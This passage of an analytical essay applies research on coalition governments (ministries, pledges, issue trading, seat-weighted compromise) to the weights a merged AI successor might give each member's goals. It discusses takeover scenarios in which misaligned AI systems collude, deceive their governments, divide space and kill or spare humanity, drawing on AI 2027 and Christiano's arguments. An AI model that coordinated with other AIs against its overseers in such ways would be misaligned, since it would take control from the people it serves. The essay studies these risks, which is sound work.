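The six countries include Ireland, so the columns are not fully independent. In both columns, the effect of holding the relevant ministry is too small to distinguish from zero. Thomson and colleagues take this as a sign that coalition partners constrain one another's ministers. But parties tend to get the ministries closest to their main issues, and may make their most ambitious pledges on those issues. If so, the comparison would understate how much a ministry helps.

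Support from another governing party had the largest estimated effect. A junior partner is therefore most likely to win the demands its partners already share, though it can claim the least credit for them. In Ireland, governments at least partly fulfilled 45% of governing parties' pledges and 38% of opposition parties' pledges, so much of what a party promises happens whether or not it is in office.

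Every pledge counts equally in these percentages. A pledge to halve national emissions would count as much as a pledge to create a small grant, so a junior partner could fulfil many of its pledges and still fail at its main aim.

In the Irish data, a pledge's cost also seems to affect whether it is fulfilled. When the economy was shrinking by 1.3% a year, a typical pledge to cut taxes had a 17% chance of being at least partly fulfilled. When it was growing by 9.1%, the chance was 71%. For pledges that involved neither tax cuts nor new spending, the chance rose only from 27% to 47%.

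### Where coalition policy ends up

Another way to measure influence is to place parties and policies on a scale, for example from left to right, and see which parties a coalition's policies are closest to. Researchers commonly assume that a government's position is the average of its member parties' positions, weighted by their seats. If a party with 14% of the coalition's seats wants policy at 10 and its partners want it at 0, the government's position would be 1.4.

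Martin and Vanberg (2014), in *Parties and Policymaking in Multiparty Governments*, tested this idea on 1,109 government bills in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. They could not directly measure each law's position on a scale, so they measured how much parliament changed each bill. They assumed that ministers introduce bills close to their own party's position, partly to impress supporters. If the final law has to match a compromise, parliament should rewrite more of a bill when the minister's party is further from that compromise.

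In their main version, a party's weight also depends on how important the issue is to it. Suppose a party with 14% of the seats cares about the environment twice as much as its partners do. Its weight on environmental bills is then

(0.14 × 2) / (0.14 × 2 + 0.86 × 1) = 0.25

Parliament changed bills more when the minister's party was further from the compromise. In an average bill of 24 articles, it would be expected to change about five if the minister's party was at the compromise, and about eight if the party was 4 points away on a 20-point scale. The party's distance from the median party in parliament made no clear difference once Martin and Vanberg took the compromise into account. Weighting the coalition parties by seats also fitted the data better than weighting them by bargaining power.

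But counting changed articles can't show which way the changes moved the law. The results were almost the same when Martin and Vanberg ignored how much each party cared about an issue, so the results are weak evidence that a green party gets extra influence over the environment. The three parliaments also have strong committees that can rewrite a minister's bill. In *Coalition government, legislative institutions, and public policy in parliamentary democracies* (2020), Martin and Vanberg argue that where institutions can enforce coalition bargains, policy should reflect a compromise.

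### Proportional or equal influence

Albarello (2023) disputes the proportional rule in *Coalition policy in multiparty governments*. Perhaps the best earlier support for the rule came from Paul Warwick, who in 2001 compared governments' declared positions with the seat-weighted averages of their member parties' positions. At first, he found that a one-point difference in the average was associated with a difference of only half a point in the government's position. This rose to almost a full point after he accounted for other influences, such as the position of the formateur's party.

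Albarello objects that such a match doesn't prove that seats determine influence. Even if all parties had equal influence except for a bonus to the formateur, policy would tend to follow seats, because formateurs are usually large parties. To separate the two explanations, Albarello used a formula that raises each party's seat share to a power, the same kind that Martin and Vanberg later applied to ministries.

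| Power in the formula | Meaning | Weight of a party like the Irish Greens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Influence in proportion to seats | 14% |
| 0.71 | Influence divided like ministries | 19% |
| 0 | Equal influence for all three parties | 33% |

Across 107 coalitions in nine Western European countries between 1945 and 1998, Albarello could reject a power of 1 (influence proportional to seats) but not a power of 0 (equal influence). Cox's model of ministries would also predict a power of 0 for fully united parties. However, the formateur and parties close to the middle of parliament had a considerable advantage, so a small party that is neither would often get less than an equal share.

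Albarello's main test uses a single left-right scale and the programmes that governments announce, while Martin and Vanberg look at what happened to bills on particular issues. A party like the Greens may have little effect on whether a government is left or right but a large effect on its climate policy. The evidence suggests that a small partner's influence on policy is often at least as large as its seat share, but how much larger is unclear.

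### Averaging on every issue or trading issues

A coalition can combine its members' goals by compromising on every issue or by trading, with each member giving way on issues that matter less to it in return for getting its way on others.

Suppose a green party has 14% of a coalition's seats and its partners, who agree with one another, have 86%. The two sides disagree about three issues. Each side divides 100 points among the issues to show how much it would gain from winning each one completely rather than losing it completely. Winning half of an issue is worth half its points.

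| Issue | Value to the green party | Value to its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Money for cycle lanes | 30 | 4 |
| Limits on farm emissions | 50 | 60 |
| Income tax | 20 | 36 |

If the coalition averages its parties' positions, weighted by seats, policy on every issue moves 14% of the way towards the green party's position. The green party gets 14 points and its partners get 86.

Suppose they trade instead. The green party gets all the money it wants for cycle lanes and gives way on the other two issues. It then has 30 points and its partners have 96. Both sides do better than under averaging because they care about different things. As in Nash's barter example, nobody has to compare one side's points with the other's.

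The green party might use its bargaining position to ask for more, since its partners could give up another 10 points before they were worse off than under averaging. That would get the green party a sixth of what it wants on farm emissions, a gain of about 8 points. At best, then, it gets everything it wants on cycle lanes and a sixth of what it wants on farming, although farming matters more to it. This is because its partners would lose much more by giving way on farming than on cycle lanes.

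| Outcome | Cycle lanes | Farm emissions | Income tax | Green party's points | Partners' points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging by seats | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14 | 86 |
| Simple trade | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30 | 96 |
| Best trade for the green party | 100% | 17% | 0% | 38 | 86 |

The percentages show how far policy moves from the partners' position to the green party's.

Averaging makes more sense if parties particularly dislike extreme outcomes. A total defeat on farming might be far more than twice as bad for the green party as half a defeat, and its members might reject a deal that ignored the issue. Trades also require trust if one side gets its reward first, as Ra'am found in Israel while waiting for promised money.

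The Irish deal looks more like a trade than an average. A compromise weighted by seats would hardly have raised the walking and cycling share of the transport budget from about 2% to 20%. The Greens got that increase, while their partners kept income tax rates from rising. The climate target is a less obvious example of a trade. It was ambitious, but most of its costs lay in the future, so Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael could agree to it in 2020 and still bargain later over which sectors would bear them.

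The weighted sum that Dai proposed for merging AI systems would favour trades of this kind. With merger weights of 0.14 and 0.86, a successor would satisfy the weak AI on an issue if the weak AI gained at least about six times as much as the strong AI lost, on whatever scale they had agreed. If the points in the example were on that scale, cycle lanes would pass this test, with a gain of 30 and a loss of 4, and farm emissions would fail it, with a gain of 50 and a loss of 60. An AI with a small merger weight could therefore fully achieve a goal that takes little from the strong AI, but might get nothing on a goal that takes a lot.

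## A merger of AI systems: from shares of power to weights on goals

The evidence from coalition governments concerns shares of power, which differ from the weights a merged AI system places on goals. A party with a tenth of the ministries runs roughly a tenth of the government, but the merged system may spend much more or much less than a tenth of its resources on a goal with a tenth of the weight.

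The difference matters for humans too. Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, was partly a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that humans could live comfortably among far more capable machines, like retirees in a foreign country, as long as the machines kept the peace with humans and with each other under the same law. Dai answered that AI systems able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves. What humans kept would then depend largely on which goals went into the merger and how much weight each goal received.

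### Compromise in proportion to power

Tomasik, in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that any compromise has to reflect each side's power, meaning its chance of winning a fight for complete control. Those chances may be roughly proportional to the sides' resources, so the proposal closely resembles Gamson's law.

In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wildlife habitats. Each side scores complete victory as 100 and defeat as 0. If they are equally strong, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists might agree to remove only 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects. Each side could then get about 60.

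Tomasik also works out a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. The possible compromises lie on a curve:

ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)² / 100

The Nash bargaining solution gives the welfarists about 34 points and the ecologists about 88. Tomasik doesn't calculate merger weights, but they can be derived from the curve. Near this solution, raising the welfarists' score by one point lowers the ecologists' by about 0.68. A successor that maximised a weighted sum would choose this solution only if the welfarists' weight were 0.68 times the ecologists', or about 0.40 to 0.60.

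| | Animal welfarists | Deep ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a fight | 20% | 80% |
| Expected score from fighting | 20 | 80 |
| Score under the Nash solution | 34 | 88 |
| Weights that produce the Nash solution | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Score if weights match power | 12.5 | 98 |

With weights of 0.20 and 0.80, the welfarists would score 12.5, which is less than they could expect from fighting, so they would refuse to merge. A weak AI may therefore need a weight well above its share of power just to make joining worthwhile.

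Tomasik is less careful about this distinction in another example. A paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, so Tomasik adds two parts of the paperclip goal to one part of the staple goal and concludes that paperclips get two thirds of the resources. That would be right for a treaty that divides resources. But if a paperclip and a staple take the same resources to make, a successor that counted each paperclip as two points and each staple as one would make only paperclips.

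The weaker side can also have something to trade. For example, if someone finds a way to fit paperclips inside staples, the staple maximiser can offer to do this in exchange for more than a third of the resources, and both sides gain.

### Whether goals can be combined

These calculations assume that each AI has a utility function it can hand over. An AI based on a neural network may not have one, or its goals may be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody can separate them. Dai has replied that the merging AIs could isolate the parts of each network that evaluate outcomes and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those evaluations, without writing their goals down. Dai also expects AI systems with separable goals to outcompete the others, because they could merge.

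Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, is more doubtful, and guesses from intuition that there is a 90% chance that a superhuman AI would need more than a year to extract its values and transplant them with over 99% accuracy. The accuracy matters because a goal with a weight of 0.05 would probably survive a 1% error in copying, while one with a weight of a millionth could easily disappear.

Gatlen also suggests that a weaker AI might be unable to tell whether a stronger partner was cheating in the design of their successor, just as a buyer may be unable to tell a good used car from a bad one. The weaker AI would want better terms to make up for the risk, perhaps better than the stronger AI would offer.

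Gatlen's alternative is a lottery. Suppose a war between the two AI systems had a 50% chance of destroying both, a 40% chance of leaving the stronger in control, and a 10% chance of leaving the weaker in control. They could instead hold a lottery that gives the stronger an 80% chance of winning and the weaker 20%, which doubles the chances of both. A lottery needs no common scale of utility, and it would suit all-or-nothing goals like those of Dai's paperclip and staple makers. But someone has to make sure that the loser is deleted, and Gatlen doubts that the two could arrange this without a stronger third party.

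### Members with different beliefs

The economist John Harsanyi showed that when all members have the same beliefs, fixed weights are efficient, or Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other arrangement would benefit one member without hurting another. Critch (2017) found in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that this result fails when the members disagree about facts.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green.

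If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out, because its choice would not depend on the colour. When Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds it gives the whole cake to Alice, and below one third it gives the whole cake to Bob.

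The solution is to let the weights change as evidence comes in:

new weight is proportional to starting weight × the probability the member gave to what the successor has observed

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their new weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and Alice gets the whole cake. If they had agreed about the colour, the weights would have stayed equal.

Desai, Critch and Russell, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in 2018 on a simulated agent that moved around a grid. One owner believed that every move would succeed and wanted the agent to reach one square. The other believed that a fifth of moves would fail and wanted it to reach a different square. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards the second owner's square, then changed direction after eight successes in a row.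 In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had thought this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and could never recover.

For a minor member, these changes could matter more than the initial bargain. Suppose an AI joins with a weight of 0.05, and its beliefs give a probability of 0.8 to each of the next ten observations, while its partners' beliefs give 0.6. Its weight rises to about 0.48. If the probabilities are swapped, its weight falls to 0.003. Coalition governments have no rule that moves ministries to the parties that made better forecasts.

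A weak AI would probably have less data and computing power than its partners, so the weight on its goals would more often fall. But this effect depends on the members still disagreeing after they know each other's beliefs, and AI systems that pooled their evidence before merging might have few disagreements left.

### Mergers in two scenarios

Both endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, include a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1. In one ending, the leading American and Chinese AI systems both have goals that their developers didn't intend. To avoid fighting each other, they persuade their governments to replace them both with Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve the two countries but actually serves a compromise between the two AI systems. The scenario doesn't give the weight of each system's goals in the compromise or describe how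 the two systems' goals differ.

In the other ending, the American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its developers, and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, secretly isn't. They divide the resources of space by relative power, so Safer-4 gets most of them. In return for a few percent more, DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government. In this ending, Consensus-1 enforces a treaty under which each system can use its share however it likes. DeepCent-2 therefore keeps its share even if its goals take more resources to satisfy than Safer-4's.

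*AI 2027* also explains how the two sides could make the change without trusting each other. They replace their computer chips in stages with ones that can run only the successor. A side that broke the agreement after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight both its rival and that 30% of its own hardware. This may solve the problem that a member can no longer threaten anyone once it has handed everything over.

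A follow-up from early 2026, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives numerical shares. Deep-2 and Agent-4, two AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's, put their chance of seizing control by force at 10%, but they get three quarters of space in a settlement with Elara-3, which serves the United States. Elara-3 accepts a quarter because war would kill many people and it prefers a small certain gain to the risk of losing everything. Deep-2 gets two thirds of its and Agent-4's combined share because it has more computing power and a stronger government behind it.

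The numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits bargaining theory, in which the side that fears failure more gets less. It also resembles how leaders formed the African cabinets, where they rewarded a group's loyalty according to the damage it could do. The minor member in this story does very well because it is destructive, and it would have had nothing to bargain with if it were harmless.

Earlier in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 joins forces with Deep-2's predecessor in what the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both work in one organisation but keep their separate goals, and each side depends on the other too much to betray it. This arrangement is closer to a coalition government than to the merger Dai described.

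### What a weight buys

Suppose three AI systems merge with weights of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and their main goals compete for the same resources. Let x be the fraction of all resources that the successor spends on a goal.

If each member's utility is x, a unit of resources is worth 0.60 when spent on the first goal, 0.35 on the second and 0.05 on the third, so the successor spends everything on the first. If each utility is instead the logarithm of x, every doubling of resources is worth the same to a member, so a goal that already has a lot gains little from more. Giving a goal a small amount more adds w/x per unit, where w is the goal's weight. The successor can't improve on its plan once w/x is the same for all three goals, which happens when each gets a share equal to its weight.

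| How utility depends on resources | Weight 0.60 | Weight 0.35 | Weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| As the square root | 74% | 25% | 0.5% |
| As the logarithm | 60% | 35% | 5% |

Only with the logarithm do weights behave like ministries.

The result changes again if the third AI's goal needs few resources. Tomasik points out that keeping present-day humans alive should take very little compared with the resources of space. Suppose it takes 0.1% of all resources, more than that adds nothing, and full success has a utility of 1. The other two utilities are again proportional to resources. Saving the humans then takes 0.1% of all resources away from the first goal, which lowers the weighted sum of utilities by 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006. The successor saves them if their survival has a weight above 0.0006, and the third AI's weight is more than 80 times that.

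For a goal that is cheap to satisfy completely, the rule is

weight needed = weight of the goal that would otherwise use the resources × fraction of resources required

If the other two members have logarithmic utilities, both lose a little and the weight needed is about 0.00095. In either case, that weight is enough for the minor goal to be fully met, as it could be when coalition partners traded issues. If the weight is below the threshold, the goal is not met at all.

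### How the scale changes the answer

The figure of 0.0006 depends on scoring every goal from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best the successor could do for it. If the first AI's utility ran from 0 to 1,000 and the weights stayed the same, saving the humans would mean a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.0006, and the third AI's weight of 0.05 would be far too small to outweigh it.

The scale of the minor party's goal matters as much. Suppose the third AI wants humans to survive and also to settle every galaxy, and survival alone counts as 1% of that ideal. Survival then adds only 0.01 to its utility, so the weight needed to save them rises to 0.06. The third AI has a weight of only 0.05, so it fails to save anyone and would have done better by asking only for survival.

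Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows how much can turn on the units. The paper is about one AI population bargaining with humanity, not a merger, but the AI's payoff has the same form as a merged utility function:

AI's payoff = (1 − α) × output of its own goal + α × human welfare

Here α (alpha) is the weight on human welfare, and κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, measured as how much of its own goal it can produce from each unit of resources. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−s × x), where x is the share of resources humans get and s is how productive those resources are. Before AI, s is 1 and humans have all the resources. If AI raises s to 5, humans can live as well as before on a fifth of the resources.

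Suppose the AI no longer needs humans and decides alone how much to give them. If s = 5, these formulas imply that it will give them at least a fifth only if α is at least as large as shown below.

| Capability (κ) | Weight needed on human welfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.9998 |

Mohseni proves that the required weight approaches 1 as capability grows if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from another unit of resources rises without limit relative to the value humans get. The proof holds for any fixed choice of units.

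The required weight rises because the scale measures output. A more capable AI produces more of what it wants from the same resources, so its goal counts for more even if α stays the same. Merging systems could avoid this by agreeing to score each goal from 0 to 1 and to adjust the scale whenever the successor became more capable. The required weight in the example would then stay at 0.35. A weak member that won a generous weight but overlooked the scale could still lose everything as the successor improved.

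### A slight preference in the strongest AI

Human survival might instead be a slight preference of the strongest AI, which has a weight of 0.60. If it makes up a fraction e of that AI's utility, its weight in the successor is 0.60 × e. Saving the humans lowers the weighted value of the AI's main goal by 0.60 × (1 − e) × 0.001. The 0.60 cancels out when the two are compared, so the successor saves the humans if e is above roughly 0.001.

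In this case the merger makes no difference. The strongest AI would have saved the humans on the same condition without merging, and its weight in the merger doesn't matter as long as its main goal is still the one that would use the resources. A preference that makes up 5% of its utility easily meets that condition. The small-party bonus would slightly lower the strongest AI's weight, but this has no effect on a goal that needs so few resources.

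The preference must be stronger if it belongs to the second AI, whose goals have a weight of 0.35 in the merger. It must then make up about 0.17% of that AI's utility, because the resources would otherwise go to a goal with a weight of 0.60.

Preferences that several members share add up. Suppose survival makes up 0.08% of the utility of both the first and the second AI. Neither would save the humans on its own, since each needs 0.1%. In the merger, survival has a total weight of 0.95 × 0.08% = 0.076%, which is above the 0.06% required. The merger saves the humans because the second AI's main goal gets nothing, while its slight preference for their survival still counts.

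### One part in a trillion

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, might spare humanity because it cares very slightly about what people want. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and Christiano thinks humans would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting any weak agents that exist. AI systems learn from human behaviour, and developers reward them for acting kindly, so they may pick up something similar. If an AI's preferences are a messy mixture, it is hard to be confident that less than a trillionth of them are kind. Christiano still gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, because a conflict or rapid industrial growth could kill them even if the AI would slightly prefer to spare them.

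Christiano measures kindness by the fraction of its resources that an AI would spend on weak agents. One reply is that an AI can care slightly about something without spending a small fraction of its resources on it, and the logarithmic and proportional cases above differ in this way. An AI with logarithmic utilities and a weight of one trillionth on human welfare would spend a trillionth of its resources on it. An AI with the same weight but proportional utilities would spend nothing unless keeping humans alive took less than about a trillionth of its resources. Christiano's argument works if kindness means a willingness to spend resources, but then it assumes more about the AI than a tiny weight in its utility function.

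Whether a weight of one trillionth is enough for human survival depends on what else the AI could use. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. For an AI confined to the solar system, leaving that light alone would give up a share of the available light about 450 times larger than that weight could justify. For an AI that could use a hundred billion stars, the share would be far less than a trillionth.

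An AI that spares humans may lose more from delay than from leaving them sunlight. If each year of delay in expanding into space loses an AI a billionth of everything it could ever reach, and protecting humans during its industrial growth takes an extra month, the AI loses about 80 trillionths of that total. A weight of one millionth is thousands of times larger than this loss, but a weight of one trillionth is too small to justify it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* accepts that misaligned AI systems might care a bit about keeping humans alive, or that others might compensate them for doing so. It also lists industrial expansion as a reason they might kill people anyway, if the motive to spare them is too weak to justify the loss.

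Nate Soares, another AI researcher, agreed that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on fulfilling their preferences in exactly the right way. But he objected that most ways of caring about weak agents wouldn't keep humans alive and well. An AI might grant people wishes that ruin them, or find something similar that it likes better and spend the resources on that. In the ending of *AI 2027* where humans lose control, Consensus-1 uses very few resources to keep something related to humans, but not what humans wanted. It kills nearly everyone, stores scans of their brains and breeds human-like creatures that approve of everything it does.

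The calculation also assumes that the AI's other goals are indifferent to humans. People who care about animals also eat them, and they spend much more on raising animals for food than on protecting them. If an AI's other goals gave it a reason to use humans in ways they would hate, a small weight on their welfare would have to outweigh that reason as well. Competition could also eliminate a very small preference for human welfare before any merger took place, because AI systems that devote no resources to humans might grow slightly faster.

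### Starting weights under different rules

Suppose the three AI systems have 60%, 35% and 5% of the power. The table shows the weights they would get under exact proportionality, Martin and Vanberg's curve for European cabinets, the equal shares that Cox's model gives to unitary actors, and a merger that leaves out the third AI. The last column shows the weight that a goal using 0.1% of resources would need.

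| Rule | First AI | Second AI | Third AI | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0006 |
| Curve for cabinets | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.0005 |
| Equal shares | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0003 |
| Exclusion | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.0006 |

If the third AI's goal is to keep humans alive, it succeeds completely under the first three rules, with plenty to spare, so the bonus from the curve is worth nothing to it. Getting into the merger is what matters, because outside it would depend on the merged system to leave it alone. If the merged system did so, the third AI's own 5% of the resources would be fifty times what it needed.

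If the third AI's goal can use unlimited resources, the curve's bonus helps it only when utilities have diminishing returns. With logarithmic utilities, the bonus raises its share of resources from 5% to 9%. With utilities proportional to resources, it gets nothing under either rule, and under equal shares the successor is indifferent between the three goals. An AI with such a goal would do better to insist on a treaty that guarantees it a share.

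A slight preference of the first AI is less likely to be excluded, because the merger can hardly go ahead without that AI. The preference has to make up about 0.1% of the first AI's utility under every rule in the table.

### A member with a millionth of the power

Some of the minor members that people worry about would be much weaker than any party in a coalition. If one of two merging AI systems has a millionth of the power, the two European estimates give it very different weights. Warwick and Druckman's line gives it 0.069 + 0.793 × 0.000001, or about 7%. On Martin and Vanberg's curve, the ratio of the members' weights is one millionth raised to the power of 0.71, so the weak AI gets about 0.0055%.

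| Rule | Weight | Costliest goal it could fully achieve, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick and Druckman's line | about 7% | about 7% |
| Martin and Vanberg's curve | 0.0055% | 0.0055% |
| Proportional | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| Equal shares | 50% | any |

The last column assumes that the strong AI's utility is proportional to resources and that both utilities range from 0 to 1. The weak AI could save humans with 0.1% of resources if the line were right, but would fall short by a factor of about 18 if the curve were right.

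No data support either figure. The smallest parties in Browne and Franklin's study had about 1% of their coalition's seats, ten thousand times the weak AI's one-millionth share of power. The line's 7% is also hard to believe for a merger. It comes almost entirely from the line's constant, which partly reflects the minimum of one ministry, and weights have no such minimum. If twenty AI systems this weak joined the merger, the line would give them a combined 138% of the weight. The curve avoids this problem and still gives the weak AI 55 times its share of power, but nobody has tested whether its slope holds for members so small.

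Both figures also assume that the strong AI has some reason to include the weak one. Mohseni's model gives conditions for this in a similar case, that of humans and a much more capable AI. Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all, and they need a fifth of the resources to live as well as before. They can get that share through exchange only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its productivity without them. Once the AI doesn't need them, they can get it only if they could destroy more than a fifth of what the AI could produce. A member with a millionth of the power could rarely do that much damage, so its place in a merger would depend on the strong AI already caring about it or about something it wants.
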